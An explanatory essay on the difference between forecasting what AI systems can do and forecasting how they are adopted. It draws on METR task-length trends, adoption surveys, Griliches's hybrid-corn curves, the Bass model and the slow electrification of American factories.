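# Forecasting how AI is deployed and forecasting what AI can do

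## From what a model can do to what it is used for

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern either capability or deployment. A capability forecast covers what an AI system can do when someone tests it or sets it up well, whether or not anybody uses it for that. A deployment forecast covers who will use the system, when, how much and for what. For example, "By 2028 a model will pass the accountancy exams" is a capability forecast, and "By 2028 a fifth of accountancy firms will let a model file tax returns" is a deployment forecast. The deployment forecast could fail even if a model passed the exams easily.

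Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system. According to *AI adoption and use*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, researchers' use of coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs code by itself) at OpenAI has recently doubled about every month.

### The stages between a method and its effects

A new method affects the world only after a series of decisions by different people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) adapt an older theory of how innovations spread and divide this series into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, list a different measure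 for each stage: benchmarks for methods, "uplift studies" for products (experiments that compare people working with and without a tool), surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. It helps to split the later stages further, since an organisation can buy a tool without using it much, or reorganise an office without gaining anything by it.

Suppose a developer trains a model that can read invoices, and a building supplies wholesaler that receives 4,000 invoices a month must decide whether to rely on it.

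Researchers at the developer choose what to train the model on, and a shortage of data, computing power or ideas can stop them. They measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. A model with a high score can still make mistakes on many invoices. Suppose it gets 97% of the fields right on a benchmark of scanned invoices. If an invoice has 12 fields and errors are independent, the model has about a 69% chance (0.97 to the twelfth power) of getting them all right. Roughly 1,200 of the wholesaler's monthly invoices would then contain a mistake, and nobody would know which ones.

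A software company now has to decide whether it can sell this. It must connect the model to the wholesaler's ledger and match invoices against orders. It must also flag doubtful readings, or the clerks will recheck everything and save little time. An uplift study could settle whether the product works by giving half the clerks the tool for a month and comparing how many invoices each group books correctly per hour. Even for the strongest models, high scores do not guarantee good results on real work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its own capability index. Product design can also change how much people use a model when its capability stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length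 before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. GPT-5 then introduced automatic switching between models, which dramatically increased the use of thinking models.

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to start using a technology. At the wholesaler, the finance director makes this decision, and an auditor's objection, a data-protection rule or a contract with another supplier can block it. Researchers usually report adoption as a share of people or firms, and the shares are quite different in surveys of American businesses that define "use" differently.

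Intensity of use, meaning how much an adopter uses a technology, can stay near zero after a contract is signed if workers distrust the technology or lack training. In the American workforce, adoption is much higher than intensity. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a series of national surveys of adults aged 18 to 64, found that 40.5% of employed people used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for work in August 2026, but only 5.3% of all working hours involved it, and the time saved came to 2.1% of hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same surveys, reports that weekly use at work rose from 28.2% of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, while hours assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. August's 5.3% is below that last figure, so a single reading of intensity should be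 treated as approximate. The average also describes few workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that the 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all hours saved. Occupation does not explain who these workers are, since *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that within most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use the technology at all.

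Even heavy use of AI may not change how an office works. If every invoice still needs the same two signatures, the wholesaler's suppliers wait as long as before. To shorten the wait, managers would have to redraw the approval rules, retrain clerks and clean up years of supplier records. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning spending on the new processes, skills, buildings or data that a technology needs before it brings benefits. Tight budgets, staff resistance or the law can stop it, and good measurements of it are scarce, though pollsters can ask workers what has changed. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) found that frequent users reported spending less time on searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. That sounds more like doing the same jobs faster than organising them in a new way.

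Nobody decides the final effect. The wholesaler may employ two fewer clerks, keep them and have them chase discounts, or lose the whole gain to competition from rivals with the same software. A change can show up in cost per invoice, payrolls and productivity statistics, but attributing it to the software requires a comparison with similar firms that did not use it.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time, including the changes in work and rules that go with it. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", they use "deployment" narrowly to mean the release of a capability in a product that people could use. In a January 2026 report, OpenAI used the term "capability overhang" for the gap that remains after such a release between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and judged that it was widening. OpenAI sells the tools,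 so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the survey figures on intensity of use also support it.

Deployment also affects capability. Steve Newman's essay *Lab vs. Life*, which summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, stresses that inventors often need lessons from actual use before they can advance. When the wholesaler's clerks correct misread invoices, for example, they produce the data that the developer lacked. Where progress depends on use in this way, a capability forecast has to include a deployment forecast.

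### How forecasters extend capability trends

Most capability forecasts extend a trend line through past measurements. Scores on a single benchmark make a poor trend line because they flatten as models approach the maximum of 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, using a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI calls the projection of such a trend a "naive forecast", and it can miss a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning (or "thinking") models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who extended the slower rate from the score of OpenAI's o1-mini that month would have expected about 147 points by June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored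 162. The choice of measure also matters, because Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

Other forecasters start from computing power. They project how much of it developers will buy, estimate how capability grows with it, and add an allowance for better software, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. The allowance is hard to estimate, and an error in it compounds over the years.

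Task length offers a scale with no upper limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses this scale. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to complete the task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success on this curve. Because the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by human time, an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks in far less than two hours.

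METR fits an exponential trend to these horizons. If H₀ is the horizon now and d the doubling time in days, the horizon after t days is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The forecast depends on the doubling time, d, which METR (2026) estimated at about 196 days over the whole record since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Over the 402 days from then to the end of 2026, a doubling time of 196 days would raise the horizon to about 20 hours, and one of 131 days would raise it to about 40.

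Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, faced this choice in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence and chose 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in a second post there, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The measurements were also becoming less reliable. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and failed too few to show clearly where its limit was. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that David Rein, who works at METR, stressed publicly that the estimate was extremely noisy. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.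 Since May, its results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so those tasks could not reliably measure the 24-hour horizon that Cotra forecast.

A trend in software tasks also does not transfer directly to work with invoices. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Trends of this kind don't show where growth will stop. METR rejects an S-shaped curve for its data because growth has not slowed and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

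### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast names a quantity, a date and a source that will be used to resolve it, that is, to settle it by comparing it with what happened. "AI will transform accounts departments" names none of these, so it can never turn out false. A checkable forecast about the invoice software might be that on 31 December 2028 the national statistics office's business survey will show at least 30% of wholesalers using software that books invoices without retyping. The time between making the forecast and that date is the forecast horizon, which is unrelated to METR's time horizon.

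The choice of source can matter more than one might expect. Cotra took part in a forecasting survey whose organisers put the combined annualised revenue of three AI developers at about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024, while a friend who looked into it arrived at about $6.4 billion. The organisers reported $30.5 billion a year later, which is a nearly sevenfold rise from the first figure but less than a fivefold rise from the second. Capability questions can be hard to settle too. Cotra had predicted that AI would probably not be able to write a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal by the end of 2026. By summer she had decided that the prediction was wrong, but in another post on Planned Obsolescence she then found the matter more ambiguous than it had seemed.

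A careful forecaster also states how uncertain the forecast is. The median is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to be above as below. An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with a one-in-ten chance that the outcome falls below it and the same chance that it falls above. Cotra's task-length forecast had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, which makes a 60% interval. Readers who mistake it for an 80% interval will overestimate her confidence. One outcome outside an interval is little evidence of overconfidence, but over many forecasts about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside the 80% intervals. If only four in ten do, the forecaster has been too confident.

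Whether a capability forecast or a deployment forecast looks worse can depend on how the error is measured. Suppose someone expects the invoice model to score 90% on its benchmark and wholesalers to put 2% of their invoices through such software. The model scores 95%, and wholesalers put through 6%. The capability forecast missed by 5 percentage points and the deployment forecast by 4, so the capability forecast was slightly worse by that measure. But the benchmark score was only 1.06 times its forecast, while the share of invoices was 3 times its forecast, so the deployment forecast was far worse as a ratio. The ratio also depends on how the benchmark is reported. If it is reported as an error rate, the forecast was 10% and the result was 5%, so the capability forecast was off by a factor of two.

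Measuring forecast error as a difference suits quantities with a fixed floor and ceiling, such as test scores, while measuring it as a ratio suits quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue, users or task length. But the same ratio can correspond to very different delays. A forecast that is too low by a factor of two is 131 days behind if the quantity doubles every 131 days, and three years behind if it doubles every three years. A comparison between capability and deployment forecasts has to use the same measure of error and the same forecast horizon for both, or any difference it finds may come from the method of comparison.

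### The claim that deployment is harder to predict

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the development of technical capabilities is more predictable than AI's social impacts." They argue that social effects emerge from interactions between a technology and the people who use it, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. Their example is *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its technical predictions proved remarkably accurate, but most of its predictions about society did not, as Kokotajlo conceded. One essay is weak evidence, and "social impacts" covers much more than adoption and use. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that users' behaviour tends to change "slowly but predictably", and see more uncertainty in institutions and coordination problems. By their account, some aspects of deployment might be fairly easy to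 forecast.

This belief is often confused with what Cotra describes as the conventional wisdom, that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate usefulness in the real world. The conventional wisdom is about the direction of errors. A forecaster who always predicts twice the actual adoption can correct this by halving the forecast, but no single adjustment can correct errors that scatter both ways.

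The claim has three versions, about timing, amount and kind of use. Timing is the date at which deployment reaches some level, such as the year in which a tenth of wholesalers let software book their invoices. Amount is the level on a given date, measured in firms, hours or money. When a technology spreads along a smooth curve, both timing and amount can be read from that curve. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the date goes with a large error in the amount, and where it is nearly flat, a small error in the amount goes with a large error in the date.

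Kinds of use have no such scale. The forecaster must first list the possible uses, and the forecast can be wrong because the list omits one. The wholesaler's clerks might use the invoice reader mainly to catch suppliers who quietly raise prices, a use nobody at the developer had thought of. Similarly, OpenAI recalls in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) being "shocked" both by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and by the creative uses they found for it, although the company knew better than any outsider what the model could do.

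## Hybrid corn and the S-shaped adoption curve

Forecasts of adoption extend trends too, but the share of farms or firms that use a technology cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%. Forecasters therefore use S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off at a ceiling, the share of possible users at which adoption stops growing. The classic study of such a curve is about corn seed.

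Breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines for several years and then crossing them. The offspring yield more than ordinary corn, but a given hybrid suits only certain growing conditions, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region. In March 1925, when nobody was selling hybrid seed, Henry A. Wallace wrote in the magazine Prairie Farmer that a revolution in corn breeding was certain to come within 10 or 15 years. Iowa's farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Few deployment forecasts have done so well on timing, though Wallace helped make his come true by founding the first company devoted to hybrid seed a year after he published it.

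### Start, speed and ceiling

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why the seed reached some states much earlier than others and then spread faster there. He fitted a logistic curve, the simplest S-shape, to the records of 31 states and of 132 smaller districts within them:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Growth in any year is proportional both to the level already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling. Because a is hard to interpret on its own, Griliches instead reported the start, the date at which the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling. At a speed of 1, acreage takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, and at a speed of 0.5 it takes eight. Iowa started in about 1936, with a speed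 of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%. Alabama started in about 1948, with a speed of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80%.

Griliches traced all three numbers to profit, either the seed companies' or the farmers'. The start depended on seed companies, which went first to places where a salesman could reach many acres of corn. Southern farmers, who had a reputation for backwardness, had no good hybrids to buy until the mid-1940s. The speed depended on how much farmers gained by switching. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explained that hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so an acre that used to produce 60 bushels gained 9 to 12, while an acre that produced 20 gained only 3 or 4. The ceiling was low where many farmers would have lost money by switching. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, it was between 30 and 60%, because the seed was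 profitable only on better or irrigated land.

The curves fit very closely, but Griliches fitted them after adoption had taken place. He chose each ceiling by plotting the data on special graph paper and trying values until the points formed a straight line, which works when a curve is nearly complete. Profit explained differences between places much better than changes from one year to the next. He tried to predict the yearly changes from corn prices, seed prices and the previous years' yields, but these variables explained nothing significant beyond the upward trend. He later described time in the logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption in the equation depends on the passage of time, whatever the cause.

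### The sociologists' objection

The rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross had interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities and found that many first heard of hybrid corn from salesmen, but that neighbours did more to persuade them. Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist from Iowa, built a general theory on studies of this kind in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He argued that a new idea spreads by communication within a social system, and that the first people to adopt it tend to have more education, higher status and more contacts outside their community. A gain in yield affects adoption only once farmers perceive it, which depends partly on whom they know and trust.

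Griliches had tried adding living standards to his analysis, but they did not help explain why some states adopted hybrid corn faster. He accepted that social position could determine which farmer in a county adopted first, but thought these differences mostly cancel out across a region. He also conceded that the effects of poverty and poor corn are hard to separate, since the two occurred together in most of the United States. The western edge of the Corn Belt was an exception. Farmers there were not poor but had poor corn, and adoption was slow.

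Griliches's explanation is more useful for forecasting total acreage, because researchers can measure a yield advantage in field trials before anyone has adopted the seed. Forecasting who will adopt first requires the sociologists' variables. We can't tell which explanation is right from the shape of the curve, since adoption can follow an S whether farmers copy their neighbours or wait for proof of profit. Most farmers did wait for proof, and almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time. The share of farmers who had tried it was therefore higher than the share of acreage planted with it, much as the share of workers who use AI is now higher than the share of working hours spent using it.

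### The Bass model

Frank Bass, who studied marketing, turned imitation into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have already bought the product. In the Bass model, the chance that someone who has not yet bought it does so now is p + qF. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who buy without regard to others, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures the pull of those who already own one. Since 1 − F of the eventual buyers are left, adoption grows at the rate

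dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

As F rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. Their product is largest when F = (q − p)/(2q). To find out when that happens, one solves the equation from a start of F = 0:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

Setting this equal to (q − p)/(2q) gives the time of peak sales:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q).

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which are typical values for consumer products, purchases peak after ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual buyers have bought. Only 3.6% buy in the first year, against about 11% in the year around the peak. Halving either coefficient delays the peak by about two years. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve, and adoption can't start without some existing users. To get the number of buyers, the forecaster multiplies F by the size of the eventual market, which is a third quantity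 to estimate.

Bass fitted the model to past sales of eleven consumer durables and estimated the size and timing of their peaks well. His forecast for colour television was a harder test, because the peak had not happened yet. The industry expected growth to continue. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million sets in 1967 and thought that smaller, cheaper sets could push them higher. Manufacturers were counting on more than 7 million, but Time's *Color TV* reported during 1967 that they had cut their estimates by a million. Bass predicted that sales would peak in 1968 at a little under 7 million and then decline. They levelled off at about 6 million in 1968 and 1969 and fell in 1970, so he was right about when growth would stop but somewhat high on the amount. But a few years later, sales were well above the 1968 level. Some of those sets were replacements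 or second sets, which the model leaves out, so total sales are not an exact test of his forecast of first purchases.

The satellite broadcaster DirecTV used the Bass model before it had sold anything. According to *The Bass Model In Action*, the company took p and q from a survey of prospective customers and the histories of similar services, and its 1992 forecast compared well with actual results from 1994 to 1999. The paper is a collection of successes, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

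### The unknown ceiling

Early adoption figures, like METR's task lengths, contain very little information about where growth will stop. Suppose a statistics office surveys 2,000 wholesalers every year about software that books invoices. The table shows the percentage using it on two logistic curves that both start at 1%.

| Year | Ceiling 30%, speed 0.56 | Ceiling 90%, speed 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
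| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 22.6 | 34.2 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 56.3 |

The curves stay within half a percentage point of each other for the first five years. Sampling error alone would be about 1.4 points either way in year five, so a forecaster could not use the survey to tell them apart. By year ten, one curve is twice as high as the other. The ceiling doesn't noticeably slow growth until adoption is a good part of the way there, and by then much of what the forecaster wanted to know has already happened.

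Statistical fitting does not solve this problem. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined a pattern found in many studies using the Bass model. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last date in the data. The estimate of q tended to fall as researchers added later years and as the estimated ceiling rose. A company that refitted the model every year could therefore conclude each time that its market was nearly full. Forecasters cannot correct for this by simply raising their estimates, because the error does not always run in the same direction. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a later study, found opposite patterns depending on which way the true curve was skewed, which a forecaster cannot see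 early on.

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that better software would not remove the problem either. The proof assumes that the Bass model is exactly right, that the forecaster sees every adoption as it happens, and that the rate of imitation is already known. If N is the eventual number of adopters and m the number so far, then for any unbiased method the expected squared error in N, as a fraction of N², is at least of the order of N²/m³. The error becomes small only when m is well above N^(2/3). Leaving constants aside, that threshold is 10,000 for a million eventual adopters, or 1% of the total. When a product spreads almost entirely by imitation, early growth is exponential, so reaching N^(2/3) takes about two-thirds of the time needed to reach the peak in new adoptions. The ceiling can be estimated sooner for products with many independent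 early buyers. The rate of imitation is much easier to estimate than the ceiling.

Real data supported this. Baek and colleagues fitted a closely related model to records of flu seasons. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of the peak's height were still off by more than 50%. When they gave the model the true size of the affected population, almost 90% of the forecasts made at that point were within 50% of the actual height.

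A recent test on home solar panels had a similar result. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared several models on quarters not used to fit them. The Bass model missed the number of new adopters by 47% on average, while the best model, in which households weigh whether to install panels now or later, missed by 16%. The study attributes the Bass model's poor result to the early stage of adoption, when the data had not yet taken on an S-shape. Adding economics does not guarantee accuracy, since a cruder financial model, in which households do not look ahead, missed by 43%.

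Baek and colleagues' proof covers only methods that learn from the adoption curve itself, but forecasters can also use other information. For Covid-19, the same researchers estimated the size of the outbreak in places that had passed their peak and used the results to forecast outbreaks in similar places that had not. Early on, these forecasts were much more accurate than those from ordinary curve fitting. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that including the time between a product's development and its launch significantly improved early forecasts, because products with a long wait also tended to take longer to reach peak sales. Griliches's work suggests using profitability in the same way, by estimating how many farms or offices would profit from the technology.

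### Curves fitted to AI

American survey data on generative AI are still consistent with very different ceilings. The FRED Blog reported that weekly use at work rose from 28.2% to 39.2% in under two years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% and a speed of 0.59 fits that rise as well as one with a ceiling of 90% and a speed of 0.30. The first curve gives 46% for mid-2028 and 49% for mid-2031, while the second gives 53% and 70%. Surveys from the quarters between the two reported figures narrow the choice only as far as their sampling error allows.

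Even the speed of adoption is uncertain when researchers disagree about what to count. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) used several sources to estimate how fast AI agents spread in five American metropolitan areas. Nine yearly figures from McKinsey's survey of companies, which cover AI of all kinds, gave a speed of 0.25. The share of job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI gave 0.13. The consultancy Gartner's projection that agents would be in 40% of business applications by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, implied about 2.1. At these speeds, the climb from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, which is Griliches's measure, would take 16 years, 31 years and less than 2 years respectively. Gartner's figure is a forecast, so it is not evidence of how fast agents are spreading.

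The study used a speed of 0.85 for the San Francisco area, a value it describes as calibrated rather than estimated, and assumed a ceiling of 92%. Its results depend heavily on the speed. At 0.85, 71% of the 236 occupations studied would face at least a moderate risk of displacement there by 2027, compared with 2.5% at 0.40.

The ceiling on AI adoption may also move, because AI keeps improving. Griliches noticed this with corn, since better hybrids could make the seed profitable on land where it had not been before. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve therefore sets the ceiling too low, and replaces it with three overlapping curves, for older machine learning, for generative and agentic AI, and for autonomous systems. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) similarly divides adoption into phases, as users go from trying a chatbot to getting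 help inside their usual software and then to delegating work to agents. This is a reasonable picture of how AI has spread so far, but each new wave needs its own start, speed and ceiling, and the latest waves have hardly any history from which to estimate them.

*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models ten linked technologies, each growing logistically towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. The full model adds supply and investment, which respond to demand. With low investment and weak links, demand overshoots and then settles. When investment is high enough or the links are strong enough, the market goes through irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Two runs that began with almost identical demand soon diverged, so if AI markets worked like this, even a forecaster with the right equations could not predict demand far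 ahead.

The evidence that they do is thin. Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not calibrate them to any real market. They compared the output by eye with trends in microprocessors and language models, which measure capability rather than adoption. They also compared it with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (tradable digital certificates) between 2017 and 2021. The tokens went through booms and busts, but people bought many of them to resell, whereas a wholesaler keeps invoice software because it saves clerks time. The model gives forecasters a reason to consider a fall in AI use as well as a plateau, but no way to estimate when a fall would happen or how likely it is.

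## Electric motors in factories, and the argument that AI will spread as slowly

Electric motors entered American factories in the 1880s, but their main benefit, a surge in manufacturing productivity, did not come until the 1920s. Farmers who planted hybrid corn, by contrast, got a larger harvest that same autumn with the same fields and ploughs. Many people who expect AI to change the economy slowly have the delay with electric motors in mind.

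### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. By various estimates, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

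Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that drove their machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way, using power from a dam upriver. Small workshops saved money by making this change because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. In large plants, steam usually remained cheaper.

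During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that powered one group of machines. Managers could shut down a department that had no work, or put it in a separate wing. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the savings typically lowered total costs by no more than about 0.75%. Anyone who judged the motor by its energy savings had little reason to expect it to transform factories.

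The large gains came with unit drive, which put a motor on every machine and eliminated the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where the shafts had hung, and move one machine without stopping the others. Factories also became brighter and cleaner. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate the average gain.

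An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company, which sold motors, recalled that many factories bought them because the company promised lower coal bills, and then found other savings that even the company had not expected. By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, to win for nearly all large tools, and one, G. S. Dunn, felt "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon use it. Yet in 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still thought the choice between group and unit drive depended on operating conditions, though unit drive seemed to predominate in new installations. Dunn had correctly predicted how motors would be used, but he expected the change far too soon.

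### Why it took until the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how the spread of electric drive lined up with productivity.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

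The electric share includes motors that only turned old line shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive. Devine therefore infers from engineering debates, machine tool design and electricity supply that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War.

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990. Three years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, two decades after the light bulb was invented. David estimated that the productivity gains came about 40 years after the first central power station, which dated from 1881.

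Much of his explanation concerns old steam-powered factories that still worked. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his paper, owners had no reason to scrap them, so the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment. Elsewhere, owners added motors but kept the old shafts and engines, which meant more capital for the same output. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design electric factories, one site at a time.

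*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studies the same period in North Carolina, and its evidence supports the same conclusion. According to a summary of the paper, established manufacturers' investments in old technology kept them from taking full advantage of electricity, and access to finance and the grid also mattered.

Machine tools were another obstacle because they had been built to run on belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Power was also expensive until the utilities grew. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the large fall in utilities' real prices to the years after 1914–17.

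Once these obstacles had eased, productivity growth rose abruptly. David and Wright found that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Higher wages may also help explain the surge in productivity. The First World War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and this change in the labour market together. David's 1990 estimate linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors. A forecaster in 1910 who understood electricity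 perfectly would still have needed to foresee the war and the change in immigration law to predict the surge.

Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, much later than America built its regional networks, but by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright suggest that later adopters can copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Despite this faster adoption, British productivity grew much more slowly than America's had in the 1920s.

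### General-purpose technologies

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, a term from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes its users' inventions more productive. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the last property "innovational complementarities". A better motor, for example, makes it more worthwhile to design a better factory, and better factories enlarge the market for motors. To forecast the effects of such a technology, forecasters have to predict what its users will invent as well as how the technology will improve.

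Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured delays on a much larger scale in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely between countries and between technologies, and it was shorter for newer technologies. The average is a poor forecast for AI in the United States because it includes many poor countries far from where the inventors worked, and because it measures how long countries took to adopt a technology, not how long the technology then took to produce benefits.

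*General Purpose Technologies* (2005), by Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, compares American electrification, which it dates from 1894 to 1930, with information technology from 1971 onwards. Computers improved much faster, judging by how quickly their prices fell, but electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries. This weakens the argument that AI will spread quickly because it is improving quickly.

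### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. The new processes and skills that a firm invests in to use a technology have lasting value, but national accounts mostly record their cost without counting them as assets. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are building these assets, and its growth looks too high once they start to benefit. On a graph, the path dips and then climbs, like a J.

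Suppose ten clerks at the building supplies wholesaler book 4,000 invoices a month, or 400 each. To prepare for its invoice software, the wholesaler hires two more people for a year to clean up supplier records and rewrite the approval rules. Twelve people now book the same 4,000 invoices, so measured productivity falls by 17%, to 333 each. But the two new employees' work is also output. If we value it at the 800 invoices a month they could otherwise have booked, total output is 4,800 and productivity is still 400.

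Two years later, eight clerks can book the 4,000 invoices, so measured productivity is 500 each, 50% above the low point. But the clerks rely on records that took two person-years to prepare. If the records stay useful for four years, a fair count adds half a person to the eight for that preparation, which gives 471 invoices per person. Leaving aside the price of the software, productivity actually stayed level and then rose by 18%.

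Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the same correction to research, software and computer hardware. They estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure, with software responsible for much of the effect. The correction depends on estimates of assets that nobody observes directly.

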